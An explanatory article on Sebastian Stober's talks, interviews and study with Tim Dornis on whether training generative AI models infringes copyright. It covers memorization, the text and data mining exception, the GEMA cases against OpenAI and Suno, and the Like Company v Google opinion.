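# Sebastian Stober's interviews and talks on generative AI and copyright

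## Who Sebastian Stober is and how he came to speak about copyright

Sebastian Stober is a computer scientist and Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg in Germany. Since 2023 he has explained to politicians, journalists and artists how companies build generative models, which are AI models trained to produce new text, images, music or other data resembling their training data. Much of that data is under copyright. In September 2024 Stober and the legal scholar Tim W. Dornis published a study arguing that training such models on protected works without permission infringes German and European copyright. The study contradicted the prevailing view among legal writers, and an alliance of authors' organisations had paid for it.

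### Research and teaching

Stober worked on music before he turned to copyright. The fullest account of his career is *Sebastian Stober*, a speaker biography from CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. He studied computer science in Magdeburg until 2005 and completed a doctorate in 2011 with a thesis on software that organises music collections to suit each user. From 2013 to 2015 he worked at the Brain and Mind Institute in London, Ontario, where he applied deep learning to the brain activity of people hearing or imagining music. He then led a laboratory for machine learning in cognitive science at the University of Potsdam, and returned to Magdeburg in 2018.

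He currently develops generative models for music and speech, and works on methods for finding out what a trained model has learned and how it solves a given problem. The second area is closer to the copyright dispute, which is partly about what a model retains of the works used to train it. His university page, OVGU Magdeburg's *Sebastian Stober*, lists courses including an introduction to deep learning, explainable and safe AI, and AI ethics.

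He is also an active musician and a founding member of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval, whose members develop computer methods for searching, describing and sorting music. This research requires large collections of recordings, so Stober has a professional interest in access to data as well as sympathy for the people who make the music.

### The lecture of April 2023

Stober gave the keynote at a "parliamentary evening" that Initiative Urheberrecht, the German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, held in a Berlin cinema on 26 April 2023. That June, the alliance published a summary of the lecture in the seventh issue of its magazine, Initiative Urheberrecht's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). Matthias Hornschuh, a composer and the alliance's spokesman for creators, wrote the summary, which includes long quotations from Stober. Hornschuh also set out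 the alliance's political demands in that issue, so he had a stake in the subject when he chose what to include. The quotations are therefore a safer guide to Stober's views than the prose around them.

Stober spent much of the lecture on the basics of AI. He recalled Eliza, an early chatbot that kept conversations going with about 250 handwritten if-then rules, and said users still confided intimate things to it. He explained that machine learning is only one branch of AI and that "learning is optimisation". He said the GPT models of early 2023 were wonderful for creative writing but unsuited to factual work, because they were designed only to produce a probable next word.

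He then said that training a large language model cost so much that only private companies could pay for it ("at the university we can forget it"), which gave them a considerable competitive advantage. Researchers, he said, urgently needed large standardised data collections to compare methods properly. He asked for clear regulatory guidelines and wanted protection to reach well beyond art and the media, to medical records and movement data from phones. It "just won't do", he said, for companies to collect all this data and make a great deal of money from it.

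Yet he did not share the fear that AI would make artists obsolete. He said a flood of AI art might even raise the value people place on human work, since a real artist has something to communicate and a real reporter has been at the scene. In most cases, he said, AI amplified existing problems rather than being the problem itself.

Stober's complaint that evening was about fairness and market power, and it covered personal data as much as songs or novels. Nothing in Hornschuh's summary suggests that he accused anyone of breaking copyright law or talked about models storing works. He made the legal argument later, with Dornis.

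### Training, copying and the TDM exception

Stober explained how training works in the technical chapter of the study *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* (Dornis and Stober, 2024). He describes a model as a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts and that determine its output. A second function measures how far an output falls short of the desired one, and training searches for parameter values that make this error small.

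To train a model on text, software typically hides a word from a sentence and has the model guess it. The software compares the guess with the word the author wrote, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable next time. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Specialists call this self-supervised learning, because the hidden words serve as the answers and nobody has to label the examples. The author's exact wording is therefore the target during training, and the later legal dispute depends partly on this fact.

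A model that perfectly reproduces its training examples may still be useless on new data, so developers test it on data it was not trained on. If a model has more capacity than its task requires, it may fit irrelevant noise or, at the extreme, memorize examples. Memorization means that specific training data become fixed in the model's parameters, so that the model can reproduce them wholly or partly. Stober notes that, for a model of a given size, more training data generally leads to abstraction instead, but he maintains that current generative models do memorize some of their data.

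Copyright law applies even before training begins, because developers first have to gather the material. Making a copy, which the law calls reproduction, normally requires the rights holder's permission. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, was developed using collections from the organisation LAION. The larger collection lists web addresses for more than five billion images, most of them protected, with short descriptions. It doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone who trains on it must download them, and each download makes a copy. Developers may also enlarge a collection by adding rotated, cropped or mirrored versions of each image, which they usually delete after use. Dornis and Stober argue that further reproductions arise inside the model and in its output.

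Whether the developer needs permission for the copies depends on the exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large collections of text or data to find information such as patterns and trends. In heise online's joint interview *Copyright and AI training*, Stober named market research, data-based science and the study of public opinion on social media as typical uses of TDM. The exception, in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive and section 44b of the German Copyright Act, allows copying for such analysis, including commercial analysis, without consent or payment. Users must have lawful access to the works and delete the copies once they no longer need them for the analysis.

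Rights holders, such as authors and publishers, can object to text and data mining (TDM) under the exception by declaring a rights reservation, often called an opt-out. For works published online, the reservation must be machine-readable so that the software collecting the data can detect it. According to Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, an opt-out neutralises the freedom that the directive otherwise grants, which encourages rights holders to negotiate licences one by one.

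Another speaker at the 2023 evening, the lawyer Niklas Maamar, had explained this rule to the audience. He said it reverses copyright, because the user need not ask permission and the author must act to prevent the use. But there was no technical standard for objecting, so the right to object had little practical effect. He proposed building on robots.txt, the file website owners have used since the 1990s to tell search engines what they may read, so that creators could forbid training, allow it, or allow it for a fee. In March 2024 he told a Bundestag committee that there was still no uniformly accepted standard, according to the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 53. Sitzung* (2024). He still defended the principle, because he said checking and licensing works individually was impossible at the scale AI developers needed. Hanna Möllers, speaking for Initiative Urheberrecht at the same hearing,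 objected that some people were producing the content while others marketed it, and demanded payment for TDM.

Dornis has doubts about the opt-out that a file format would not resolve. In the heise online interview, he asked how anyone could add a reservation to books already in print, or to every copy of a work already circulating on the web, and whether developers would respect it when crawling.

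All of this assumes that training a generative model is a form of TDM. Maamar assumed this in 2023. Politik & Kultur's *KI und das Urheberrecht* takes the same view, stating that training on protected works needs no consent unless the rights holder has made a valid reservation. In *Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training* (2025), Stieper writes that the regional courts in Hamburg and Munich have also adopted this view, and cites Dornis and Stober as the notable dissenters.

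### The commission and the authors

Initiative Urheberrecht commissioned the dissenting study in spring 2024, about a year after Stober's lecture, according to its press release *Studie deckt auf* (5 September 2024). The alliance represents some 140,000 authors and performers through 45 member organisations, in fields including fiction, journalism, music, photography, acting and game development.

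Stober and Dornis clearly divided the work on the study, though public discussion tends to blur who did what. Stober wrote section 2, on the technology, which is about a quarter of the main text. Dornis is responsible for sections 3 to 6, which cover acts of infringement, the exceptions, the applicable law and jurisdiction, and wider questions about human creativity. The prefatory note doesn't assign the introduction or the summaries to a single author. The finding that generative training falls outside the TDM exception therefore rests on Dornis's legal sections, although Stober's section compares TDM with training on a technical level and provides much of the basis for the finding.

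Stober and Dornis both told heise online that they had begun "with an absolutely open mind". In a second joint interview, in the ninth issue of Initiative Urheberrecht's magazine, *Kunst und KI* (2024), Dornis said he had never been committed to a direction or to particular results. Stober said he had taken part largely because he hoped the study would allow politicians to make better decisions. He wanted a debate based on scientific facts, free of coverage driven by interests.

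Outsiders can't check statements about someone's state of mind, so these should not count for much in either direction. The circumstances are easier to assess. The alliance already had a position. Hornschuh had called the TDM rule misguided in 2023, and the alliance's demands included consent and payment for training. The alliance chose the question, and one of the two experts it chose was Stober, who had already given its keynote and criticised the AI companies from its stage. It also ran the publicity, including the press release of 5 September, in which Möllers, not Stober, spoke of large-scale theft of intellectual property.

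The study itself also shows signs of partisanship. In the introduction, Dornis and Stober describe asking ChatGPT why generative training does not count as TDM. They concede that the question was "somewhat biased" and quote at length the answer, which accepts its premise. This seems to be a joke, but it is an odd thing to include in an expert report.

However, the authors disclose the commission at the front of the study, state that the views are theirs alone, and acknowledge that most legal writers seem to disagree with them. They disclosed the funding again in an article for the journal of Stober's music research society. The alliance announced that article in Initiative Urheberrecht's *Generative AI, TDM and the phenomenon of training data memorization* (2025). Stober's professional interests also don't fully match the commissioner's, since a narrower TDM exception could make it harder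 for people in his field to assemble the data they need.

The commission probably matters more for the legal claims than for the technical ones. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it reproduces a given text, regardless of who paid for the first report. The meaning of "text and data mining" in a directive is far more open to interpretation, so readers have good reason to look for the opposing argument.

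### Appearances since 2024

Stober's first traceable appearance of 2024, at the Bundestag hearing on 20 March, preceded the study. He represented his university and was one of five guests, alongside Maamar, Möllers and representatives of a trade union and the AI industry. According to the minutes, which report his remarks in indirect speech, he called AI a powerful tool that could, very roughly, automate any activity in which people make decisions within a second. He said generative AI was now extending this automation to creative work.

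Presentations of the study followed in September. Initiative Urheberrecht's release of 1 October, *Dringender politischer Handlungsbedarf* (2024), dates the Berlin event to 30 September. The heise online interview followed the study's release in early September 2024, since its introduction calls the study new, but its exact date is unclear. The imprint dates the magazine's ninth issue to December 2024. CEPIC's *To Opt-Out, or to Opt-In, That Is the Question* (2025) announced Stober for a panel the following spring on how rights holders should control the use of their work.

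| Date | Venue | Format | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | Bundestag Committee on Culture and Media, Berlin | Expert hearing | Bundestag minutes, in indirect speech |
| 5 September 2024 | European Parliament, Brussels; host Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament | Presentation of the study with Dornis | Press release from Initiative Urheberrecht, with a quotation from Stober |
| 30 September 2024 | Haus der Presse, Berlin | Press conference with Dornis | Press release from Initiative Urheberrecht, with a quotation from Stober; photographs in the magazine from Initiative Urheberrecht |
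| After the study's release in September 2024; exact day unclear | heise online | Joint interview with Dornis | Edited text, originally in German, with an English translation |
| December 2024 | Ninth issue of the magazine from Initiative Urheberrecht | Joint interview with Dornis | Edited text in German |
| 14 May 2025 | CEPIC 2025 | Panel on opting in and opting out | Announcement from CEPIC; no recording or transcript found |

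The alliance also held its annual copyright conference on 25 November 2024, but its account of the day, Initiative Urheberrecht's *Europa braucht starke Urheberinnen und Künstler* (2024), does not mention Stober. Stober's article of 28 February 2025, which the alliance publicised in Initiative Urheberrecht's *GenAI + transparency* (2025), is about source documentation, a record of which works or web pages an AI provider used, kept so that rights holders can ask about them. In both joint interviews, the editors attribute each answer to Stober or Dornis by name.

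## The September 2024 presentations in Brussels and Berlin: what models memorize

Stober and Dornis presented their study in the European Parliament in Brussels on 5 September 2024. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat member, hosted them. Initiative Urheberrecht issued a press release that day under the headline "Study reveals: AI training is copyright infringement". In the release, Stober himself made a narrower claim, that current language models and diffusion models memorize parts of their training data, wholly or partly. (Diffusion models, which many image generators use, turn random noise into a picture step by step.) He said end users can therefore reproduce those parts with "suitable prompts".

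The headline is Dornis's conclusion. He said in the same release that training is not text and data mining, that it infringes copyright, and that he saw no valid exception in German or European law. Voss welcomed this conclusion as proven. Stober's statement supports a claim about some works in some models. It isn't enough to support the headline by itself, because training also uses works that the model does not memorize, and an exception might cover the copies.

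It was easy to leave out the word "parts" when describing what models memorize. In the executive summary of their study, Dornis and Stober write that current models memorize "the training data", without specifying how much. heise's *Study for rights holders*, a news report on the Brussels event, explained this as data "kept in their memory, so to speak". Stober's chapter is more careful and rules out a separate memory of that kind.

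The two men presented the study again at a press conference in Berlin on 30 September. Three days earlier, the Hamburg Regional Court had ruled in a dispute over the LAION image collection. Judges in Munich later built on that ruling when they considered memorization.

### How a passage gets into the parameters

Today's generative models retain text through the small adjustments that training makes to their parameters, not in a separate store of documents. A passage that appears on hundreds of websites leads to hundreds of adjustments towards the same wording, compared with only a few for a passage that appears once in the data.

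Stober explains the effect of repetition by a model's limited capacity. A model trained on a large collection can store small fractions of it at best, and the capacity it uses for one text is no longer available for general patterns. Memorizing a text is therefore useful only if the text comes up often. His examples include stock phrases, Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", road signs, logos and famous faces. He considers it a sign of poor training if a model memorizes rare and unrepresentative material.

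Stober cites experiments, published in 2023, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted several language models with excerpts from the models' training data. Within a family of models, the larger ones memorized two to five times more than the smaller ones, and text that was repeated often in the training data was easier to extract. Longer excerpts made extraction easier by orders of magnitude. The excerpts were typically 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Stober points out that whoever runs such a test must already know some of the text. He compares extraction to tunnel vision because, once the prompt matches a memorized passage, one continuation dominates and each further token leads the model deeper into the tunnel.

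Whether a model reproduces a memorized passage word for word depends heavily on how the software picks each token. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, as long as the preceding ones were right. If the software picks at random according to these probabilities, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. With a probability of 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But if the software always picks the most probable token, the passage comes out complete every time in both cases. Judged by its output alone, a model with the same parameters can therefore look like a faithful copy of the passage or a very incomplete one.

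It helps to distinguish memorization, a state of the model's parameters, from regurgitation, which happens in its output. In *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, Stober and Dornis (2025) argue that regurgitation is enough to prove memorization, provided that the prompt did not contain the repeated material and coincidence can be ruled out. The reverse does not hold, because a model may have memorized a text that no prompt ever brings out. This logic is sound, but it creates a difficulty for developers, since no number of failed attempts to extract a work can prove that the model has not memorized it.

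### How much models memorize

Stober varies in how he describes the amount of training data that models memorize. His 2024 chapter says that they have capacity for "small fractions" of the data at best, and shortly afterwards that they memorize a "not inconsiderable part". The 2025 article says "substantial portions". These phrases leave very different impressions, and none is a measurement, but they could all be true because a tiny fraction of a web-sized collection is still a great deal of text.

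The available figures come from particular tests. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 verbatim passages of training data from OpenAI's GPT-2, and OpenAI helped confirm the matches. For images, Stober cites experiments by Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues on models including Stable Diffusion. Prompts containing the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced a copy of a specific sofa from the training data in about 20% of cases.

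Somepalli's team also found that copying became weaker as the training collection grew, and saw no significant copying when they steered a model with a simple category instead of a text prompt. They had taken their text prompts from the training data, which probably made copying more likely. Stober adds that researchers only estimate the total for a large model, because checking it against all its training data would take too much computing power.

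Researchers have not settled on what to count as memorization. Ghosh and colleagues compared several measures in 2025, and Stober and Dornis report that the results often differed on which strings a model had memorized most. One measure is whether the model can repeat a string. Another, which Ghosh's team introduced, tries to exclude what a model could have worked out from its general command of the language. If any fluent writer might complete a sentence in the same way, a model's ability to do so is poor evidence that it contains somebody's work. Under the more refined measures, many strings that earlier researchers had called memorized posed no privacy threat.

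Ghosh and colleagues also found that a model cannot learn a language optimally without partly memorizing some training sequences. This finding counts against the idea that memorization is mainly a symptom of poor training, and it matters in law.

### GEMA v OpenAI: nine song lyrics

GEMA, the German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics and that this was unlawful reproduction. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the output.

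OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data, so the court only had to compare the originals with the chatbot's output. It did not look for the lyrics in the model's parameters. GEMA's lawyers had asked questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and "What is the chorus?", without web search. For some of the tests, they used custom versions of the chatbot with instructions describing it as an expert that knew all song lyrics. The judges still considered the prompts very simple and the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

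OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show the court how that could be done, it gave the chatbot a riddle of thirteen small tasks, such as naming another word for "without breath" and writing 6 times 6 as a number. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's questions were nothing like the riddle.

The evidence is much less complete on how much of each song the models had memorized. For five songs the chatbot returned large parts of the text, but for the other four the court relied on shorter passages. The 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" was exactly right, but the verse that followed was invented. For "Männer", only the first four lines, 15 words in all, matched exactly. The judges nevertheless wrote that the models had absorbed the lyrics "completely". GEMA argued that the models contained the full texts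 and that random token selection had garbled the output. That is possible, as the arithmetic above shows, but comparing outputs with originals cannot establish it. Token probabilities would have been better evidence. The judges described methods that use them, but found the comparison sufficient.

The judges needed little further legal argument to treat memorization as reproduction. EU law protects authors against copies by any means and in any form, and German courts ask whether the work is fixed in a physical form that can make it perceptible, with technical aids if necessary. The judges compared the parameters to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is spread through the file. GEMA therefore did not have to identify a distinct block of data for each song. The judges also did not think it mattered exactly how memorization works.

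LG München I accepted that the TDM exception applies in principle to training language models. In the court's view, the exception covers the copies developers make when they assemble a dataset, and analysing those texts for grammar, vocabulary and connections of meaning is also text and data mining. But the court held that the exception does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there serves no further analysis. Dornis had gone further, arguing that the exception does not cover generative training at all.

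OpenAI had argued that rights holders who put lyrics online consent to their use in training. The judges replied that authors did not have to expect such a use, and cited Dornis and Stober's study in support. This is a legal argument, which is Dornis's field. On memorization, the judges instead cite Carlini and colleagues and other researchers. Stober's account of the technology agrees with the judges' account, but he draws on some of the same research, so the ruling does not independently confirm what he says.

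OpenAI has appealed. Stober and Dornis describe the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### GEMA v Suno: six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA's second case, which LG München I (2026) decided on 31 July 2026, was harder to prove. It concerned Suno, an American company whose software generates complete songs, and the dispute was about the music rather than the lyrics. The six works included "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the software the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. They then compared the resulting recordings with the originals.

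GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". The other four songs took 14, 12, 8 and 4 attempts. For each song, GEMA then chose the recording that it thought showed the infringement most strikingly.

If a single attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 176 attempts have roughly a 60% chance of at least one success, and Suno's generator makes two recordings per prompt. The chosen recording is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get the song. It is still good evidence of memorization if the match is long and exact, because such a coincidence would be very improbable even after several hundred tries. Choosing the closest of several hundred recordings is a problem if the resemblance is looser. The problem is much smaller for "Mambo No. 5" and "Rasputin", for which GEMA made four and eight attempts, respectively.

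Suno argued that the lyrics themselves determined the rhythm and the outline of the melody. GEMA replied that they determine only which syllables are stressed. I think most musicians would side with GEMA. Schubert and Loewe, for example, set the same Goethe poem, "Erlkönig", to quite different music.

Suno also distinguished regurgitation, meaning exact copies, from "memorization effects", which include outputs that only resemble training data. It said these effects prove nothing about what a model contains. GEMA answered that researchers don't use the term. Stober and Dornis do use it, but they treat such effects as sufficient proof of memorization. Their definition is too broad for that, because it includes "benign statistical regularities". A chord sequence common to thousands of pop songs, for example, cannot show that a model has memorized one of them.

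After listening to the originals and the generated recordings and hearing a witness, the court upheld most of GEMA's claims. Its order forbids Suno to reproduce the songs in Germany by storing them "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in its models. Suno had argued that parameters hold only the results of analysis and that, in any case, the TDM exception covers copies at every stage. The court rejected that defence for the copies in the model. The order also covers copies made for training in the United States, for which Suno had relied on fair use, the American rule that permits some uses without the rights holder's consent.

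### Whether parameters contain copies

Both companies denied that a model contains any copies. OpenAI said its models learn relationships between words from the training data as a whole, and that the probability of a particular sequence arises only when a user enters a prompt. On this view, equating memorization with reproduction confuses the ability to generate a text with possession of it. Stober and Dornis counter that a music CD or an ancient papyrus contains encoded information, and would still contain it if nobody knew how to decode it.

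The comparison leaves out the prompt, which can also supply information. In OpenAI's riddle, the user supplied nearly all of it. A fairer test is how much of the work the prompt already contained. GEMA's questions about "Über den Wolken" contained little more than the title, and the chatbot returned the first verse and the chorus word for word. With web search off, the missing words can only have come from the model, so the companies' objection is factually wrong for passages like these.

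Suno also argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. This is a good reply to the claim that a model memorizes its training data as a whole, and it is consistent with Stober's chapter, but it does little to answer a claim about six hits. Suno asked why its model should have retained precisely those songs. The likely answer is repetition, because famous songs appear many times in covers, compilations and re-uploads.

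It remains open whether such a state of the parameters is legally a reproduction. The legal scholars Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine cite decisions of the EU's Court of Justice to argue that a copy must be something one can clearly delimit. LG München I answered that the leading decision was about whether the taste of a cheese can be a protected work, and did not set that requirement for copies. That seems a fair reading of the case. But the judges acknowledged that the highest courts have not yet settled how far the reproduction right and the TDM exception reach. A Hungarian case has meanwhile brought questions about generative AI before the Court of Justice.

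Even if the Munich judges are right, their finding is much narrower than the headline of September 2024, because it concerns works that a model has memorized. A passage in the OpenAI ruling would come much closer to that headline, since the judges wrote that the TDM exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology.

Much then depends on whether memorization can be avoided, a question Stober has answered in two ways. In 2024 he listed remedies, such as removing duplicates from the data and changing the error function, and treated the memorization of unrepresentative material as a fault that better training could reduce. In the 2025 article, he and Dornis write that partial memorization very likely cannot be avoided completely. OpenAI told the court that it could not entirely rule out the regurgitation of training data. The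 judges, however, stated their point as a condition and based their decision on the nine lyrics that the models had demonstrably memorized, at least in part.

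## The interviews after the study: what models learn and whether they create anything new

In their two joint interviews, with heise online and with the magazine of Initiative Urheberrecht, Stober and Dornis turned from what models memorize to what they learn. The legal question is whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining (TDM). The answer affects every work in the training data, even works the model retains nothing of. If the TDM exception does not cover generative training, developers in the EU generally need permission for the copies they make, however well they prevent memorization.

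### Mining for insights, training for output

Stober told heise online that data mining extracts new information, patterns and findings from large collections of data. A company that mines its sales records, for example, learns about its customers. He added that people can misuse such knowledge, and cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data for political advertising.

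Developers build generative models to produce new data that resemble the training data, which in Stober's view brings no new insight. He told the magazine that such models "merely multiply the same content". In the heise online interview, he concluded that the TDM exception does not apply, because the purpose is completely different.

In their 2025 article, Stober and Dornis describe generative training as approximating a probability distribution. If the data are folk songs, training adjusts the model until melodies that resemble folk songs have a high probability and random strings of notes a very low one. Software can then draw new melodies from the model. By contrast, a program that detects a song's key or finds a recording from a hummed tune gives its user information about existing music.

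The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Stober and Dornis count separating a singer's voice from the band as mining, even if a generative model cleans up the result, because the separated parts can provide new insights. Their test therefore depends on the purpose rather than the technique, but the same model can be used both to gain insights and to generate content. Stober named the study of public opinion on social media as a typical use of TDM, and anyone can now give a language model ten thousand posts and ask which of them complain about rents. The 2025 article's claim that a modern generative model "cannot directly be used to discover interesting patterns" understates what people do with these models.

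Stober also asked heise online's readers to distinguish collecting data from training on it. Different parties often do the two, and once a collection exists, many people can use it to train many kinds of models. He accepted that the TDM rules allow people to collect data for training AI models, but he objected to generative training.

Suppose a university collects recordings to develop software that recognises chords, and a company later trains a song generator on the same files. In Stober's view, the university's copying was lawful but the company's training was not. The English summary of the study, Dornis and Stober's *Copyright law & training of generative AI* (2024), likewise lists copying during collection and copying during training as separate acts. Researchers in Stober's own field assembled many collections for analysis, and he and Dornis warn that people who publish such datasets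 now face a legal risk if others train generative models on them without permission. It is also unclear how to treat a collection whose makers do not yet know which models anyone will train on it.

### Facts and expression

Dornis's legal premise is that copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts. He told the magazine that conventional mining searches data for facts, for instance in medical diagnostics, while generative training goes far beyond "purely semantic information". It draws on everything in a work, including characteristic motifs, an artist's stylistic habits and other elements of expression. In the abstract of their study, he and Stober distinguish semantic information (what a work conveys) from syntactic information (how its words, notes or shapes are arranged). They equate syntactic information with what copyright protects.

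A mining program might, for example, extract the river, the date and the number of damaged houses from thousands of newspaper reports of floods. A language model is trained to predict each next word in those reports, so it also learns from their wording. Stober's account of the technology supports Dornis on this point.

But equating syntax with protected expression goes too far. The order of the words in "the river rose overnight" is syntax, and nobody owns it. Copyright does not normally protect a style as such, either. Mining can also use expression, as when a scholar counts the turns of phrase in an anonymous play to identify its author. Stober and Dornis concede this in the 2025 article, but reply that the intent is then usually analytical. The legal premise then depends on Stober's claim about purpose, because mining and AI training use the same kind of information.

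heise online also asked about the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that requires providers of general-purpose models to respect rights reservations made under the TDM exception. This requirement would be odd if the exception did not cover training in the first place. Dornis replied that neither the Act nor its legislative materials, correctly interpreted, support that conclusion, and that lawmakers had not examined the technology thoroughly enough. In the 2025 article he and Stober add that the Act is mainly about product safety. That is true, but they also acknowledge that the lawmakers of 2024 knew about the issue. The reply therefore works better against arguments from the 2019 directive, which predates the generative AI boom, than against arguments from the Act.

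### The case for treating training as mining

The strongest argument against Stober and Dornis is the wording of the directive. It defines TDM as any automated technique that analyses digital text and data to produce information, with patterns, trends and correlations given only as examples. The definition does not require the information to be new or interesting. Those conditions come from the data-mining textbooks that Stober and Dornis cite. Training is automated, it analyses text, and it produces parameters that record patterns and correlations.

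Stober can answer that developers want the output and that the parameters are only a means to it. But mining is nearly always a means to something. For example, a market researcher mines customer data so that a client can sell more, and Stober accepts this as a standard case of mining.

A guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, applies the definition in this way, so that it covers both building a corpus from lawfully accessible sources and copying the data while developing an algorithm that estimates probabilities. The post treats memorization as an unintentional error that may count as incidental. Calling it unintentional is less convincing, because researchers have found that optimal learning of a language involves some memorization, and developers know this.

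Stieper takes a middle position on that point. He accepts that the TDM rules in principle cover generative training for scientific research, but doubts that they readily cover permanently storing works in a model's parameters. The Munich judges made a similar distinction in the GEMA cases. Stieper also wrote a legal opinion, *Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Text und Data Mining* (2025), for the German library association. Like Initiative Urheberrecht, the association had an interest in the expert opinion it sought, because a broad exception lets libraries assemble texts for researchers.

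Stober and Dornis give three arguments against the view that generative training merely extends data mining. The first is that lawmakers probably had conventional uses in mind in 2019, such as better search algorithms. The second is that mining uses only the features relevant to a task, while a generative model has to capture the structure and style of the whole collection. The third is that generative models produce output that competes with the works, which mining does not usually do.

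The argument about competition is the best of these because it does not depend on a definition. Under the three-step test, EU law confines copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder. Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor at the Humboldt University in Berlin, described the conflict to the Bundestag's culture committee in February 2026. She explained that generative training requires a great many protected works, and that rights holders fear companies will use their works to build applications that replace them (de la Durantaye, 2026, *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien*).

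The IPKat post replies that unreasonable harm must be proved case by case, with economic analysis rather than legal opinion. This seems right, but it requires evidence about lost income, which neither Stober's technical chapter nor the interviews provide. Lawyers outside the EU are still arguing too. *Training von KI-Modellen und Urheberrecht* (Thouvenin, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) reports an intensive debate in Switzerland and abroad about whether, and on what conditions, developers may use works for training.

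### Like Company v Google

Dornis expected lawsuits to bring more clarity, though perhaps more slowly than people would like. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled in its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), and its ruling may not address training.

One of Like Company's Hungarian web portals reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, it described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, which the article did not mention. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company relies on the special right that press publishers have over the online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

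Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion to the Court of Justice of the European Union on 3 November 2026. Advocates General advise the Court independently before the judges decide, and their opinions do not bind it. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his advice. He advises the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of them. For the sake of completeness, he added that the TDM exception generally permits developers to train language models on protected works.

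That clearly rejects the study's main legal conclusion. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, agrees with Dornis that training involves reproductions. He interprets the exception by its wording, context and purpose, and finds that the three-step test does not call for a different interpretation. He warns, though, that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges follow his advice and leave training aside, the German courts will have to wait for another case.

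Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar attaches two conditions. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect rights reservations. Szpunar accepts a reservation in robots.txt, and even one in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. He seems stricter on access than Stober and Dornis, who write that the rules for non-commercial research cover even pirated material that anyone can download freely.

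In his advice, Szpunar draws the same distinction between facts and expression as Dornis, but applies it to the answers chatbot users receive rather than to training. A court can compare such an answer with the original text. Gemini can fetch articles from the web while it prepares an answer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar thinks the answer can repeat the facts in an article, but may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses the wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

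### Interpolation and extrapolation

Many developers train their models in the United States, where the European exception does not apply. Dornis told the magazine that European rights holders then depend on how American courts apply fair use, but that European law applies once a company offers users in Europe a model containing memorized works. American judges consider, among other things, whether a use is "transformative". The magazine asked Stober whether generative AI creates transformative works.

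Stober said the whole debate depended on the meaning of "transformative". From an artistic or creative standpoint, he would reserve the word for work that explores completely new territory. In his account, a generative model can interpolate between the examples in its training data, but a transformative work has to extrapolate beyond them.

The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" come from mathematics. Suppose a program has learned from dance tunes with speeds between 90 and 130 beats per minute. If it writes a tune at 117, it interpolates, even if no tune in the collection had exactly that speed. A tune at 40 beats per minute would be an extrapolation.

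The distinction is easy to apply to a single feature, but a recording has thousands, and almost any new recording will fall outside the known range on at least one. If a new piece has a 99% chance of staying within the range on each of 1,000 independent features, its chance of doing so on all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. By this measure, even a dull pop song would usually count as extrapolation, so Stober can't have meant the mathematical test literally. He meant a judgement about which differences matter in art, which can't be calculated with a formula.

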